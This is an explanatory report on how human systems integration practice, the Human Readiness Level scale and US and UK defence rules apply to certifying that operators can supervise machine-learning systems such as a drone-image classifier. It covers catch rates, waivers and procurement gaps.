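# Applying human readiness levels and systems-integration standards to AI procurement

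## What it means to certify that operators can supervise a machine-learning system

Human systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing and buying a system together with the people who will operate, maintain and support it. The US Army made it a formal programme in 1986, and other armed forces and civilian agencies have since adopted it. The Human Readiness Level (HRL), a newer tool in the same tradition, rates from 1 to 9 how ready a technology is for safe and effective use by its intended users. It comes from *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process*, a 2021 standard of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a US professional body. Defence buyers use both to avoid paying for equipment that works in the lab but fails when soldiers use it. Both are hard to apply to machine-learning systems, because the operator's main job is often to catch the machine's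 mistakes.

### The buyer's problem

When a contract or policy promises human oversight of an AI system, someone on the buyer's side has to show that the human can provide it, which is much harder than writing the promise.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI systems for classified work to the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract. The department may not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that need "approval by a human decisionmaker". The contract also cites a department directive that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to pass testing, to ensure that these systems "perform as intended in realistic environments before deployment".

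That last clause is about testing the machine. The published wording doesn't specify how often or how quickly the human decision-maker must recognise a bad recommendation, though OpenAI published only the language it considered relevant, so the rest of the contract may go further. The company also promises to keep its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". This puts more people near the system but leaves open whether any of them could stop a given error in time.

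Many programmes face the same problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A month earlier it had issued a strategy that puts speed first. Civilian buyers are in a similar position. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that federal agencies as a whole reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Evidence about operators is slow to gather because it requires real analysts, training time and a realistic workload, so a push for speed is likely to leave less time for gathering it.

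### Supervision in four steps

Supervision means noticing that a system is wrong, understanding how it is wrong, deciding what to do, and acting before the harm is irreversible. For example, an analyst might supervise an image classifier that scans drone pictures, draws a box around anything it classifies as a military vehicle, and sends the flagged pictures to the analyst. Maven, a Pentagon project started in 2017, is similar. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and, according to GAO, directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time.

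Suppose the classifier labels a farmer's water tanker as a missile truck.

To notice the error, the analyst has to look at the vehicle as well as the label and see that the two do not match. This requires a sharp enough image, knowledge of what a missile truck looks like, and time to check.

Understanding an error means working out what kind it is. A shadow may have caused a single misclassification, or the classifier may mislabel every tanker of that type, in which case dozens of earlier flags are suspect too. An analyst can reject a single odd flag without knowing the cause, but needs to know it to decide what to do about the others.

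Depending on that diagnosis, the analyst might reject the one flag, ask for a second picture from another sensor, recall the earlier flags, or recommend switching the classifier off in that district. The analyst may lack the authority for some of these choices.

Supervision can fail because a correction arrives too late, even if the analyst makes no mistake. Suppose the false flag appears at 13:40 and a planning team fixes its target list at 14:00. The analyst has a queue and doesn't open the picture until 13:52. The analyst spends three minutes comparing it with an earlier pass and two more choosing what to do, then withdraws the flag. The withdrawal takes five minutes to reach the planners and arrives at 14:02, after they have fixed the list.

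HFES's standard sorts human capabilities in much the same way, into perception, information processing (attention, memory and decision-making) and action. The four steps split information processing in two and add a deadline.

Where every step is necessary, the chances multiply:

P(error stopped) = P(notice) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(decide rightly, having understood) × P(act in time, having decided)

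If an analyst succeeds at each of the four steps nine times in ten, they will catch about 66% of errors (0.9⁴) and miss about a third. These figures are invented, but because failures accumulate across steps, there is reason to distrust any claim of oversight based on one step alone, such as a survey in which operators say the display is clear.

The classifier can also miss a real missile truck. No box then appears, so the analyst has nothing to check and can find the truck only by searching the raw pictures, which is the work the buyer acquired the classifier to save. A buyer therefore has to decide early whether "supervising" the system includes catching what it misses or only vetting what it flags, which is a much smaller promise.

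### What human systems integration covers

The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) summarises the idea as "system = hardware + software + human" and concludes that a programme should evaluate the three together. This approach was meant to correct an old habit of putting the technology first and relying on training to deal with the human side. *Human Systems Integration*, by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, describes projects that did this and had high staffing and training costs as a result. The Army's 1986 programme, MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), was among the first attempts to correct this.

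US defence practice divides the field into seven domains:

- Manpower is the number and mix of people (military, civilian and contractor) that a system needs, which the guidebook calls the "spaces".
- Personnel is the "faces": the aptitudes, knowledge, skills and experience that those people must bring.
- Training gives them the particular skills the system demands and keeps those skills from fading.
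- Human factors engineering fits displays, controls and tasks to what people can perceive, remember and do.
- Safety and occupational health deals with design features that could injure people, make them ill or lead them into accidents.
- Force protection and survivability concerns protecting people from attack, including accidental attack by their own side.
- Habitability covers living and working conditions such as light, noise, temperature and sleeping quarters.

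For the analyst and the classifier, the first four matter most, and they conflict with each other. The guidebook warns that cutting manpower can increase the demands on training, but it also recommends automation to reduce operators' workload and keep staffing costs down. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but following both makes supervision harder. If the business case for the classifier is that half as many analysts can do the same work, each remaining analyst has more flags to judge and less time for each, which weakens oversight even if nobody intended it.

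HSI also offers the useful practice of measuring equipment and operators separately as well as together. In Schwartz and colleagues' example of an air-defence radar, the mission measure is the probability of a positive detection, and beneath it are separate measures of the radar's resolution and the operator's ability to identify the target. The same division applies to the classifier. A supplier can measure its accuracy on a set of test pictures without involving an analyst, but the analyst's skill at spotting wrong labels needs a separate measure, and the mission depends on how many of the classifier's wrong labels the analyst misses.

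### Technology readiness and the two kinds of test

The Technology Readiness Level (TRL) rates a technology's maturity from 1 to 9, regardless of who uses it. NASA created the scale in the 1970s and formalised it in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. Level 4 requires components that work together in a laboratory, level 6 a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment, and level 9 a system proven in successful missions. Programme managers, engineers and suppliers all know the scale, which is a large part of its value.

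The human readiness scale copies the form of the technology scale so that the two can be used side by side, level for level. Chris DeLuca, the official whose team handled the adoption, said that until then the department had been unable to "quantify and communicate" how mature a programme's human systems integration was. The classifier illustrates the gap, because engineers could move it well up the technology scale by running it on recorded drone footage and scoring the labels, without involving an analyst.

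Testing is similarly divided into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, the developer and the programme office find out whether a system meets its specification. For the classifier, they might run it on ten thousand labelled pictures and count the correct answers. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, such as a night shift, a full queue, poor pictures and a commander asking for results. Only operational testing is likely to show whether people can supervise the system, and only if the test contains errors for them to catch and someone records whether they catch them.

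The choice of participants matters as much as the setting. The guidebook tells programme managers to use a "truly representative sample of the target population". A supplier's staff would poorly represent newly posted analysts because they know the classifier's weak spots.

*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports GAO's 13 recommendations and its finding that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with four leading practices in product development: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using linked digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback in repeated rounds. Late feedback is expensive to act on. HFES's standard cites estimates from the 1990s that changing a system costs 60 to 100 times more once its design is final. The multiple is probably lower for software that a supplier can update every week,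 but retraining every analyst after a change to the display is still expensive.

### What is different about machine learning

Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can find the line, and a tester can compare it with the written requirement. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. The classifier's developers choose a type of model and a training procedure and supply many labelled pictures, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels match the given ones well enough. Because nobody writes a rule for "missile truck", no document fully specifies what the classifier will do with a picture unlike those it learned from, such as a truck under snow or a tanker with a tarpaulin over it. A training course can therefore teach the analyst the errors that testers have already seen, but nobody can guarantee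 that there are no others.

### Rating, qualifying and certifying

"Ready", "qualified" and "certified" refer to findings about different objects. A buyer who treats them as degrees of the same thing and accepts one in place of another can end up with a signed document that is irrelevant to whether operators can supervise the system.

The HRL standard sets out only to rate technologies. It defines human readiness as the readiness of a technology for use by its intended users in the intended environment, and it excludes the "current physical or mental readiness of human operators" from its scope. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, who chaired the committee that drafted the standard, says in Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* that the scale does not measure "an operator's transitory fitness for duty". This limit is reasonable, because a rating that fell whenever an analyst was tired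 would not help a programme manager. But a hurried reader could easily think the term "human readiness level" describes the operators themselves.

Qualifying an operator means judging that a particular person is ready for the work, for example that an analyst has passed the course, recognises the relevant vehicles, has kept in practice and is fit for tonight's shift. Units and training schools make such judgements all the time, and most have nothing to do with procurement. The term can be confusing because the HRL standard also defines a "qualified system" as one that has passed an established approval process for its intended mission. That definition does not cover whether the particular person operating the system is qualified.

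Certifying that operators can supervise a machine-learning system is a judgement about the system and its operators together. A certificate is a signed statement by a named authority that a specified system and user group passed a specified test under specified conditions. Every item in that definition is needed. Without the conditions, a result from a quiet afternoon would also cover a night attack, and without the user group, a result from veterans would also cover recruits.

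A high rating for the classifier and a qualified analyst are not enough to certify that the analyst can supervise the classifier. Suppose testers rated the classifier highly in trials at 200 flags an hour, and the analyst passed every exam. The unit then moves to a busier sector, where flags arrive at 900 an hour, or one every four seconds. A proper check takes ten seconds, so the analyst can check at most two flags in five, even though the rating and the exam were both sound.

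The upper levels of the HRL scale address joint performance by calling for tests of the whole human-machine system with representative users, meaning participants who share the relevant characteristics of the people who will use the fielded system. Results from such tests could provide much of the evidence for a certificate. According to the standard, however, the scale focuses on how far a programme has completed its human systems activities and processes. The standard gives no detailed procedure for the underlying assessments and leaves qualified experts to determine whether a programme has dealt with each element satisfactorily. A programme can do all of this conscientiously without setting the share of errors that operators must catch.

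### The question the evidence must answer

Any such threshold needs both a catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that operators detect and correct in time, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. If a classifier raises 1,000 flags and 50 are wrong, a team that withdraws 40 of the wrong flags and 19 of the 950 correct ones has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Neither rate means much alone, because an analyst who rejects every flag has a perfect catch rate but makes the classifier useless.

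Whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the ten wrong flags that got through. It may be enough for a system that sorts pictures for later study, but it is hard to see who would approve it where a flag can lead to a strike.

The assessor then has to determine whether the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both stay within limits set before the test began, for this version of the system and for operators from this group working under these conditions. Can human systems integration and the HRL scale, as they stand or with changes, produce the evidence to settle that?

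## Finding which human-factors requirements apply and which can be waived

Before testing anyone, a buyer has to find out which rules apply to the purchase and who can waive them. American rules come in layers. Congress passes statutes, the department issues directives and instructions to its own staff, and most technical standards bind a supplier only if a contract cites them. Each layer is more specific than the last but also easier to drop, which is the main difficulty in basing a certificate on these rules.

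### What Congress requires

Section 902 of Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) makes HSI a legal duty. It requires the defence secretary, through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, to "coordinate and manage human systems integration activities" throughout the department's acquisition programmes. DeLuca (2023), in *Updates on Human Systems Integration Governance and Responsibilities for Department of Defense*, quotes the sentence in a conference briefing. (The slide gives the law's date as 3 January 2019, but the bill became Public Law 116-92 on 20 December 2019.)

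The duty rests on senior officials, and the sentence doesn't specify any analysis, test or result. An under secretary could plausibly meet it with a steering committee and a guidebook, both of which exist, and a particular programme could neglect its operators without anyone violating section 902. Congress had already passed an earlier provision on responsibility for HSI, and the Department of Defense's *FY11 DoD HSI Management Plan* described how the department would satisfy it.

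Two newer acts apply more directly to particular programmes. According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the Department of Defense to review the HRL standard for possible use in its procedures and to report the readiness level of all major development and acquisition programmes. HFES worked for years to get the provision passed. The HFES summary mentions no minimum level, so the department could presumably comply by reporting low levels.

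The next year's act, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. The team could include operators in its testing procedures, but none of these requirements obliges it to.

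Operational testing has firmer legal backing, since a separate statute stops a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until that testing is complete. However, the drone-image classifier may never count as a major programme, and because it is software, it has no production rate to limit.

### The instruction that binds programme managers

DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dated 1 April 2022, sets out the practical duties. It runs to 16 pages, by DeLuca's count, and replaced a two-page enclosure to an older instruction. It covers general duties, then planning, then each of the seven domains of human systems integration (HSI). The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, says on its page *Human Systems Integration (HSI)* that the programme manager's main duty is to plan for HSI early and carry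 it out throughout the product's life.

In practice this means a management plan, a task analysis, a human-error analysis and testing with users. For the classifier, the task analysis would break the analyst's work into steps such as opening a flag, comparing the label with the vehicle, and accepting or withdrawing the label. The human-error analysis would look for what could go wrong at each step, such as the analyst accepting a false label because the last fifty were right. In user testing, analysts would then use the real display.

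The instruction sets no numerical pass mark for operator performance. A programme manager could do all of this work, find that analysts miss half the wrong labels, record the finding as a risk and still comply. For a certificate, this is the largest gap in the American rules. It is partly deliberate, because no single number would suit a radar, a truck and a payroll system, but the instruction could have required each programme to set its own.

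The programme manager remains responsible for the planning. According to DAU, the manager must make sure that the HSI staff of the military service or agency are "aware of and engaged with" the teams that develop and review programme documents. This requirement gives the specialists input without the power to block decisions.

The systems engineering plan (SEP), which sets out how a programme will do its technical work, provides a more formal check. DeLuca's briefing states that the plan must contain HSI elements, and a named authority must approve it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) lists what the plan must include "unless waived by the SEP approval authority". One official could therefore excuse a programme from parts of the plan years before anyone proposed a special board to do so.

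Instruction 5000.88 also requires programmes to check frequently with end users and to manage HSI risks throughout the programme's life. A companion instruction on testing, 5000.89, requires the test plan to account for operators in end-to-end live scenarios. This requirement is the closest in any of the instructions to a test of supervision, provided the classifier makes some mistakes during the scenario.

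Instruction 5000.95 still appears to be in force. The department's HSI web page cited it as the source for the definition of HSI in May 2026. DeLuca also cites it as current in the abstract of *HSI Standards for Optimizing the Human in DoW Acquisition*, a talk given after the HRL scale was adopted. But an assessor should check the date on the latest copy, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to align its AI-related policies with new priorities.

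### Standards that bind through the contract

Instructions bind the department's staff but not its suppliers, so the buyer has to put any requirement for a supplier in the contract, usually by citing a standard.

The broadest standard is SAE6906A, SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023). Its 113 pages cover what prime contractors and subcontractors must do to plan and carry out HSI, from design through to disposal, but not the government's own HSI work. An appendix lists every requirement as a separately numbered "shall" statement, so a buyer can easily remove or change those that don't suit the programme. The standard recommends this process, which engineers call tailoring, and another appendix explains how to do it for different kinds of acquisition.

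Tailoring the requirements is sensible, because a programme that buys an image classifier has no use for requirements about sleeping quarters. But the person who waives those can just as easily waive one that matters, such as the workload analysis.

Three older military standards, all of which Risser and Lacson (2015) include in a list of HSI documents, cover narrower ground:

- MIL-STD-46855 sets out a human-engineering process. The contractor works out which functions to give to people and which to machines, analyses the critical tasks, estimates workload, applies the results to the design and tests whether people can do the job.
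- MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria. The contractor must meet detailed requirements for such things as displays, controls, labels, alarms and the space a person needs to work in.
- MIL-STD-882 covers system safety. The contractor identifies hazards, rates each by severity and likelihood, reduces the risk and passes what remains to someone with the authority to accept it.

MIL-STD-46855 is the most useful of the three for supervision. A proper analysis of a critical task covers the information the operator needs, the information actually available, how the operator evaluates it, the decision, the action and the time allowed. These closely match the four steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting in time. The analysis describes how an analyst ought to catch a mislabelled tanker, but a buyer still needs a test to find out how often analysts actually catch one.

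MIL-STD-1472 helps with only the first step, where it can ensure that the analyst can read the label and hear the alarm. A classifier that assigns high confidence to a wrong label raises no alarm, and the analyst may be more likely to believe a false label that is easy to read than one that is blurred.

MIL-STD-882 classifies software partly by how much control it has over a hazard. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene goes in the highest category, and software that only gives an operator information for a decision goes in a lower one. A lower category generally requires less rigorous checking of the software. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to point to a human supervisor, but the standard sets no minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch to justify the lighter checking. However, the standard's order of preference for dealing with hazards starts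 with designing them out and puts procedures and training, which rely on people, last. An assessor who finds "the analyst will check" in a hazard log can cite that order and ask what else the supplier tried first.

In *HSI Contracting and Acquisition Language Analysis Across DoD, Military, and Industry Instructions*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Lynn (2023) compared Defense Department directives, the services' own instructions and industry standards, looking for language that a contract could use. Lynn found the language inconsistent and unclear about how and when programmes should carry out human systems integration (HSI). This creates "excessive flexibility", which can leave a programme with inadequate HSI or none. Lynn recommends that the department put definite wording in its own instructions, and offers templates for statements of work.

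The study is a 61-page student capstone based on documents. It did not follow programmes to see how their operators fared, so it can't show how much harm the loose wording did. It came out three months before SAE revised its standard, but the revised standard still applies only if a buyer chooses to cite it, which was a large part of the problem.

### Whether the Pentagon has adopted the readiness scale

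The Department of Defense has officially adopted ANSI/HFES 400, the human readiness level (HRL) standard, and announced the adoption on 1 August 2025. At least one paper from 2025 described the adoption as still under way. DeLuca's talk abstract lists ANSI/HFES 400 and SAE6906A as the two non-government standards that the department has adopted for this work.

Adoption means that the department accepts a private standard for repeated use, so a programme office can cite it without having to defend the choice. No contractor has to follow it until a contract requires it. Judi See, who led the writing of the standard and is naturally hopeful about it, spoke at a 2026 engineering forum in Florida. Marjorie Censer, editor of *Aerospace America*, reported See as saying that the Pentagon now treats human readiness and technical readiness as equals, and that contractors will follow "because it's going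 to be put on their contracts". See's remark about contracts is a forecast, and for now the reporting duty in the 2025 act is the stronger obligation.

### Human judgement in autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is the only directive here that deals directly with human control over automated force. The current framework dates from 25 January 2023, when the department reissued an earlier directive and created a working group to support it (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*).

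The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them clear feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also train operators and commanders in the system's capabilities, limits and behavior under realistic conditions.

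These are good requirements, and an assessor could turn each into a test, but the directive doesn't do so. "Appropriate" has no fixed value because the right amount of judgement differs between a missile-defence gun with seconds to fire and a drone that loiters for hours. The directive also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. That definition includes the deadline that other rules lack, but it covers what the design must permit, not whether a tired operator would actually step in.

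Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A supplier may retrain a machine-learning model several times a year, and someone has to judge whether a new version differs enough to need another review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

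The drone-image classifier is probably not a weapon system if it only sends flagged pictures to an intelligence analyst. If engineers connect it to a weapon and an operator still picks each target, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous system, which must meet the design and training requirements but is exempt from the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. On supervision, CSIS's argument is stronger in at least one respect, because an analyst's failure to notice a false label can be just as deadly when the label and the missile belong to separate programmes.

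In June 2026 the president gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. As of late 2026, it's unclear whether the department met the deadline, so a buyer should confirm which edition applies before citing a paragraph.

Congress may also legislate. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one bill would write human judgement and some of the directive's testing rules into law, but does not specify what that judgement would involve. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft that would also have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills". The draft's prospects are uncertain, according to the article, and the House version is less extensive.

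The organisation around these weapons is also changing. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### What a programme can waive

The easiest way to avoid a human-factors standard is not to cite it, which needs no waiver and may leave no record. In January 2026, the Department of War added a more powerful route. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) directed the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where blockers must be removed. HSI isn't on the list, but user testing is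 a form of test and evaluation.

The board cannot waive section 902, the duty to report readiness levels, the AI assessment framework or operational testing for major weapons programmes, because Congress mandated them. Instruction 5000.95 is department policy, so the board appears able to waive the management plan, the task analysis, the error analysis and the user testing. The statutory duties that would remain are mostly general or administrative, and most of the work that would show whether an analyst can catch a bad label could be waived.

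According to DeLuca's 2023 briefing, the under secretary for research and engineering is also responsible for developing HSI policy. The office that develops the requirements therefore also runs the board that can waive them. This could work well, because the office employs people who understand what a programme would be giving up. But those people, who would be expected to object to a waiver, work for the official who grants it.

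Courtney points out that the board deals with blockers one at a time, and only after they arise. Until someone gets a waiver, the instruction still applies, and a buyer who wants operator testing can keep requiring it.

In its other major change, the strategy directs the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The target concerns general-purpose models from commercial suppliers, so it would not apply to a classifier trained specially on drone pictures, but it would probably apply to a chatbot that summarises the classifier's flags for a commander. GenAI.mil, one of the strategy's projects, aims to give such models to three million military and civilian staff, who are too varied for any single sample to represent.

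The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to review their buying processes so that they can bring in the newest models quickly. It also orders them to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it rigorously. A board that answers to the defence secretary could hardly waive a presidential order, so the memorandum is a firmer basis for requiring testing than the department's own instructions.

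The memorandum provides a stronger basis for testing machines than for testing their operators. It ties its testing requirement to confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, none of which is a measure of operator performance. It does address people through "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". That is close to a definition of supervision, but it sets no time limit for acting and doesn't specify who must have the ability. A buyer could reasonably argue that a system is not controllable if its intended users miss half its errors. The memorandum also required an AI curriculum for national security staff and standard testing methods, both due within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. Those methods would be the obvious place to require tests with operators.

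### Whether the need for speed justifies the waivers

The strategy treats military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth made the same argument in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, calling barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Delay does harm people. If a newer model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, each month of delay leaves analysts with twice as many to catch, and they will miss some.

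Fast fielding can also support good human factors practice. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback within days. HSI specialists have for decades asked for early and repeated contact with users. A fast programme that collects soldiers' feedback every week serves them better than a slow one that consults them only once, after the design is final.

Some critics of the strategy accept part of this. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the barriers that the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal" but object that nothing has replaced them. On 1 May 2026 the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations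 of its priority projects. They add that rushed evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it.

Kane and Chaudhry overstate their case against NSPM-11. They write that it mandates deployment within a month, but the 30-day target appears in the January strategy, not in the memorandum. They also say that it names no office responsible for assurance. That is true of assurance as a whole, but the memorandum does tell the defence secretary (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to write test methods.

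The conflict over schedules is harder to dismiss. Courtney reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. Getting that down to 30 days means cutting something, and tests with operators are an obvious candidate because they are slow to run. Frequent model replacements also make some of what analysts have learned obsolete. An analyst may spend weeks discovering that one model confuses tankers with missile trucks, then receive a replacement that handles tankers well but fails on something else.

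The strategy could make this worse because it bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Analysts who accept every flag without checking it would produce high usage figures. The effect on missions might eventually reveal the errors, but someone may have acted on them by then.

On balance, the argument for speed is convincing where mistakes are minor and reversible, as when a model drafts a memo that its user will read anyway. It is weak where an undetected error can lead to a strike, because the feedback from the field would then come from the strike itself. The 30-day target applies to both cases, so a buyer who wants to treat them differently will have to write that into the programme.

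### How British rules compare

Britain calls the practice human factors integration. The Ministry of Defence's standard for it, Def Stan 00-251, works much like SAE6906A. It sets requirements for suppliers, takes effect through the contract and allows tailoring. It also has the same weakness, since a project team can't enforce the standard if they leave it out of the contract.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, has no close American equivalent. It is an internal directive, published in November 2024, that covers the ministry's AI in general, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It implements principles that call for clear human responsibility and for the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. It also gives defence organisations a senior officer responsible for AI. The drone-image classifier would clearly fall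 under it, even if it were not connected to a weapon. Like the American rules, it relies on the word "appropriate" and sets no general catch rate, so a British assessor would also have to choose one.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can waive it | What it requires on supervising automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 902, Public Law 116-92 | The defence secretary and the under secretary for acquisition | Only Congress, by changing the law | Nothing specific |
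| Fiscal 2025 defence act | The department | Only Congress, by changing the law | A report on readiness levels; HFES mentions no minimum |
| DoD Instruction 5000.95 | Programme managers | Apparently the Barrier Removal Board | Task analysis, error analysis and user testing, with no pass mark |
| DoD Instruction 5000.88 | Programme managers and their engineers | The plan's approval authority, for elements of the plan; apparently the board | Repeated checks with end users |
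| SAE6906A | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The buyer, by tailoring or omission | An HSI process; nothing on automation in its stated scope |
| MIL-STD-46855 | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The buyer, by tailoring or omission | Analysis of critical tasks, including decisions and time |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The buyer, by tailoring or omission | Usable displays, controls and alarms |
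| MIL-STD-882 | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The buyer, by tailoring or omission | Safety categories that depend partly on whether someone can intervene; no catch rate |
| ANSI/HFES 400 | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The buyer, by omission | A rating of readiness for human use; no catch rate |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Defence organisations that develop or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary, for the senior review, in urgent military need | "Appropriate" human judgement, understandable interfaces and training |
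| January 2026 AI strategy | The department | The secretary | Fast feedback from operators; no test of supervision |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | The president | "Controllable" systems and trained staff; no measure of operators |
| Def Stan 00-251 (UK) | Contractors, if the contract cites it | The project team, by tailoring or omission | A human factors process; no general catch rate |
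| JSP 936 (UK) | Ministry of Defence organisations | The ministry | Clear human responsibility and "appropriate" understanding |

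## Rating a system on the Human Readiness Level scale

A contract that cites ANSI/HFES 400 gets the buyer a Human Readiness Level from 1 to 9 and a written justification for it. The rating's value as evidence for a certificate depends on the work done to produce it and on whether a different assessor would have given the same rating.

### Where the scale came from

Hector Acosta proposed human readiness levels in 2010, at a meeting of the Aerospace Medical Association. The same year, Eric Phillips wrote the first nine-level version as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, which Acosta supervised. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) reports that 15 specialists in human systems integration and defence acquisition found Phillips's version useful for planning and managing risk but wanted fuller descriptions of the levels.

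In 2014 Michael O'Neil, at the same school, designed a different tool for the Coast Guard. It rated each HSI domain from 1 to 5 for its effect on whole-system performance, and separately recorded whether the work was behind, level with or ahead of the acquisition phase. The HRL scale has no equivalent of the performance rating, the part of O'Neil's tool that a buyer worried about missed errors would most want.

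Mica Endsley, chief scientist of the Air Force from 2013 to 2015, argued for requiring the nine-level version alongside TRLs. A Defense Department working group then wrote more detailed definitions. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, Endsley explains that generals already understood the TRL scale, so the HRL developers tried to match its levels.

Sandia looked into using the scale in its nuclear weapons work. In *Human Readiness Levels in the Systems Engineering Process at Sandia National Laboratories*, See, Craft and Morris started from the problem that the laboratory had no way to estimate whether a technology was ready for its operators. They interviewed 26 designers and developers and found that product teams consulted human factors specialists little or not at all. The interviewees liked the idea of the scale but didn't want to add another process to their existing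 ones.

In 2019 Sandia, Old Dominion University and the Naval Postgraduate School formed a second working group, which grew to 38 experts from 25 organisations. A smaller committee turned the group's scale into a standard, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved in September 2021. ANSI standards need a review every five years, so this one was due for review in 2026. See has been collecting suggestions for changes. HFES's *Technical Standards* page still listed the 2021 edition in May 2026.

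The names of the levels changed several times during the scale's development. *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield) gives the published wording. A January 2021 HFES draft describes the work at each level at length, but an assessor should check the details against the final edition, which is free to download.

### Levels 1 to 3: research and requirements

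Each level has yes/no questions and exit criteria, meaning the evidence needed before a system can move to the next level. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a version that had 74 questions across the nine levels. In *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, Steelman and Handley group the levels into three phases, starting with basic research and development.

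At HRL 1, the team works mostly on paper and in the laboratory, and reports what researchers know about the relevant human abilities and limits. For the drone-image classifier, that would include how well people spot a wrong label and how their attention fades when wrong labels are rare. The team doesn't have to run any trials, and any participants can be students or colleagues. Before moving to the next level, the team must have identified the key human behaviours and limitations, some preliminary scenarios of use and the likely performance problems.

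At HRL 2, specialists turn this knowledge into design guidelines. They study how people perform on older or comparable systems, for instance by interviewing analysts who search raw drone footage and reviewing their past mistakes. They also draft descriptions of the users' tasks and choose candidate measures of success, such as accuracy, response time, types of error and workload. They can include a catch rate among these measures. The guidelines, task descriptions and measures are the evidence needed to leave HRL 2.

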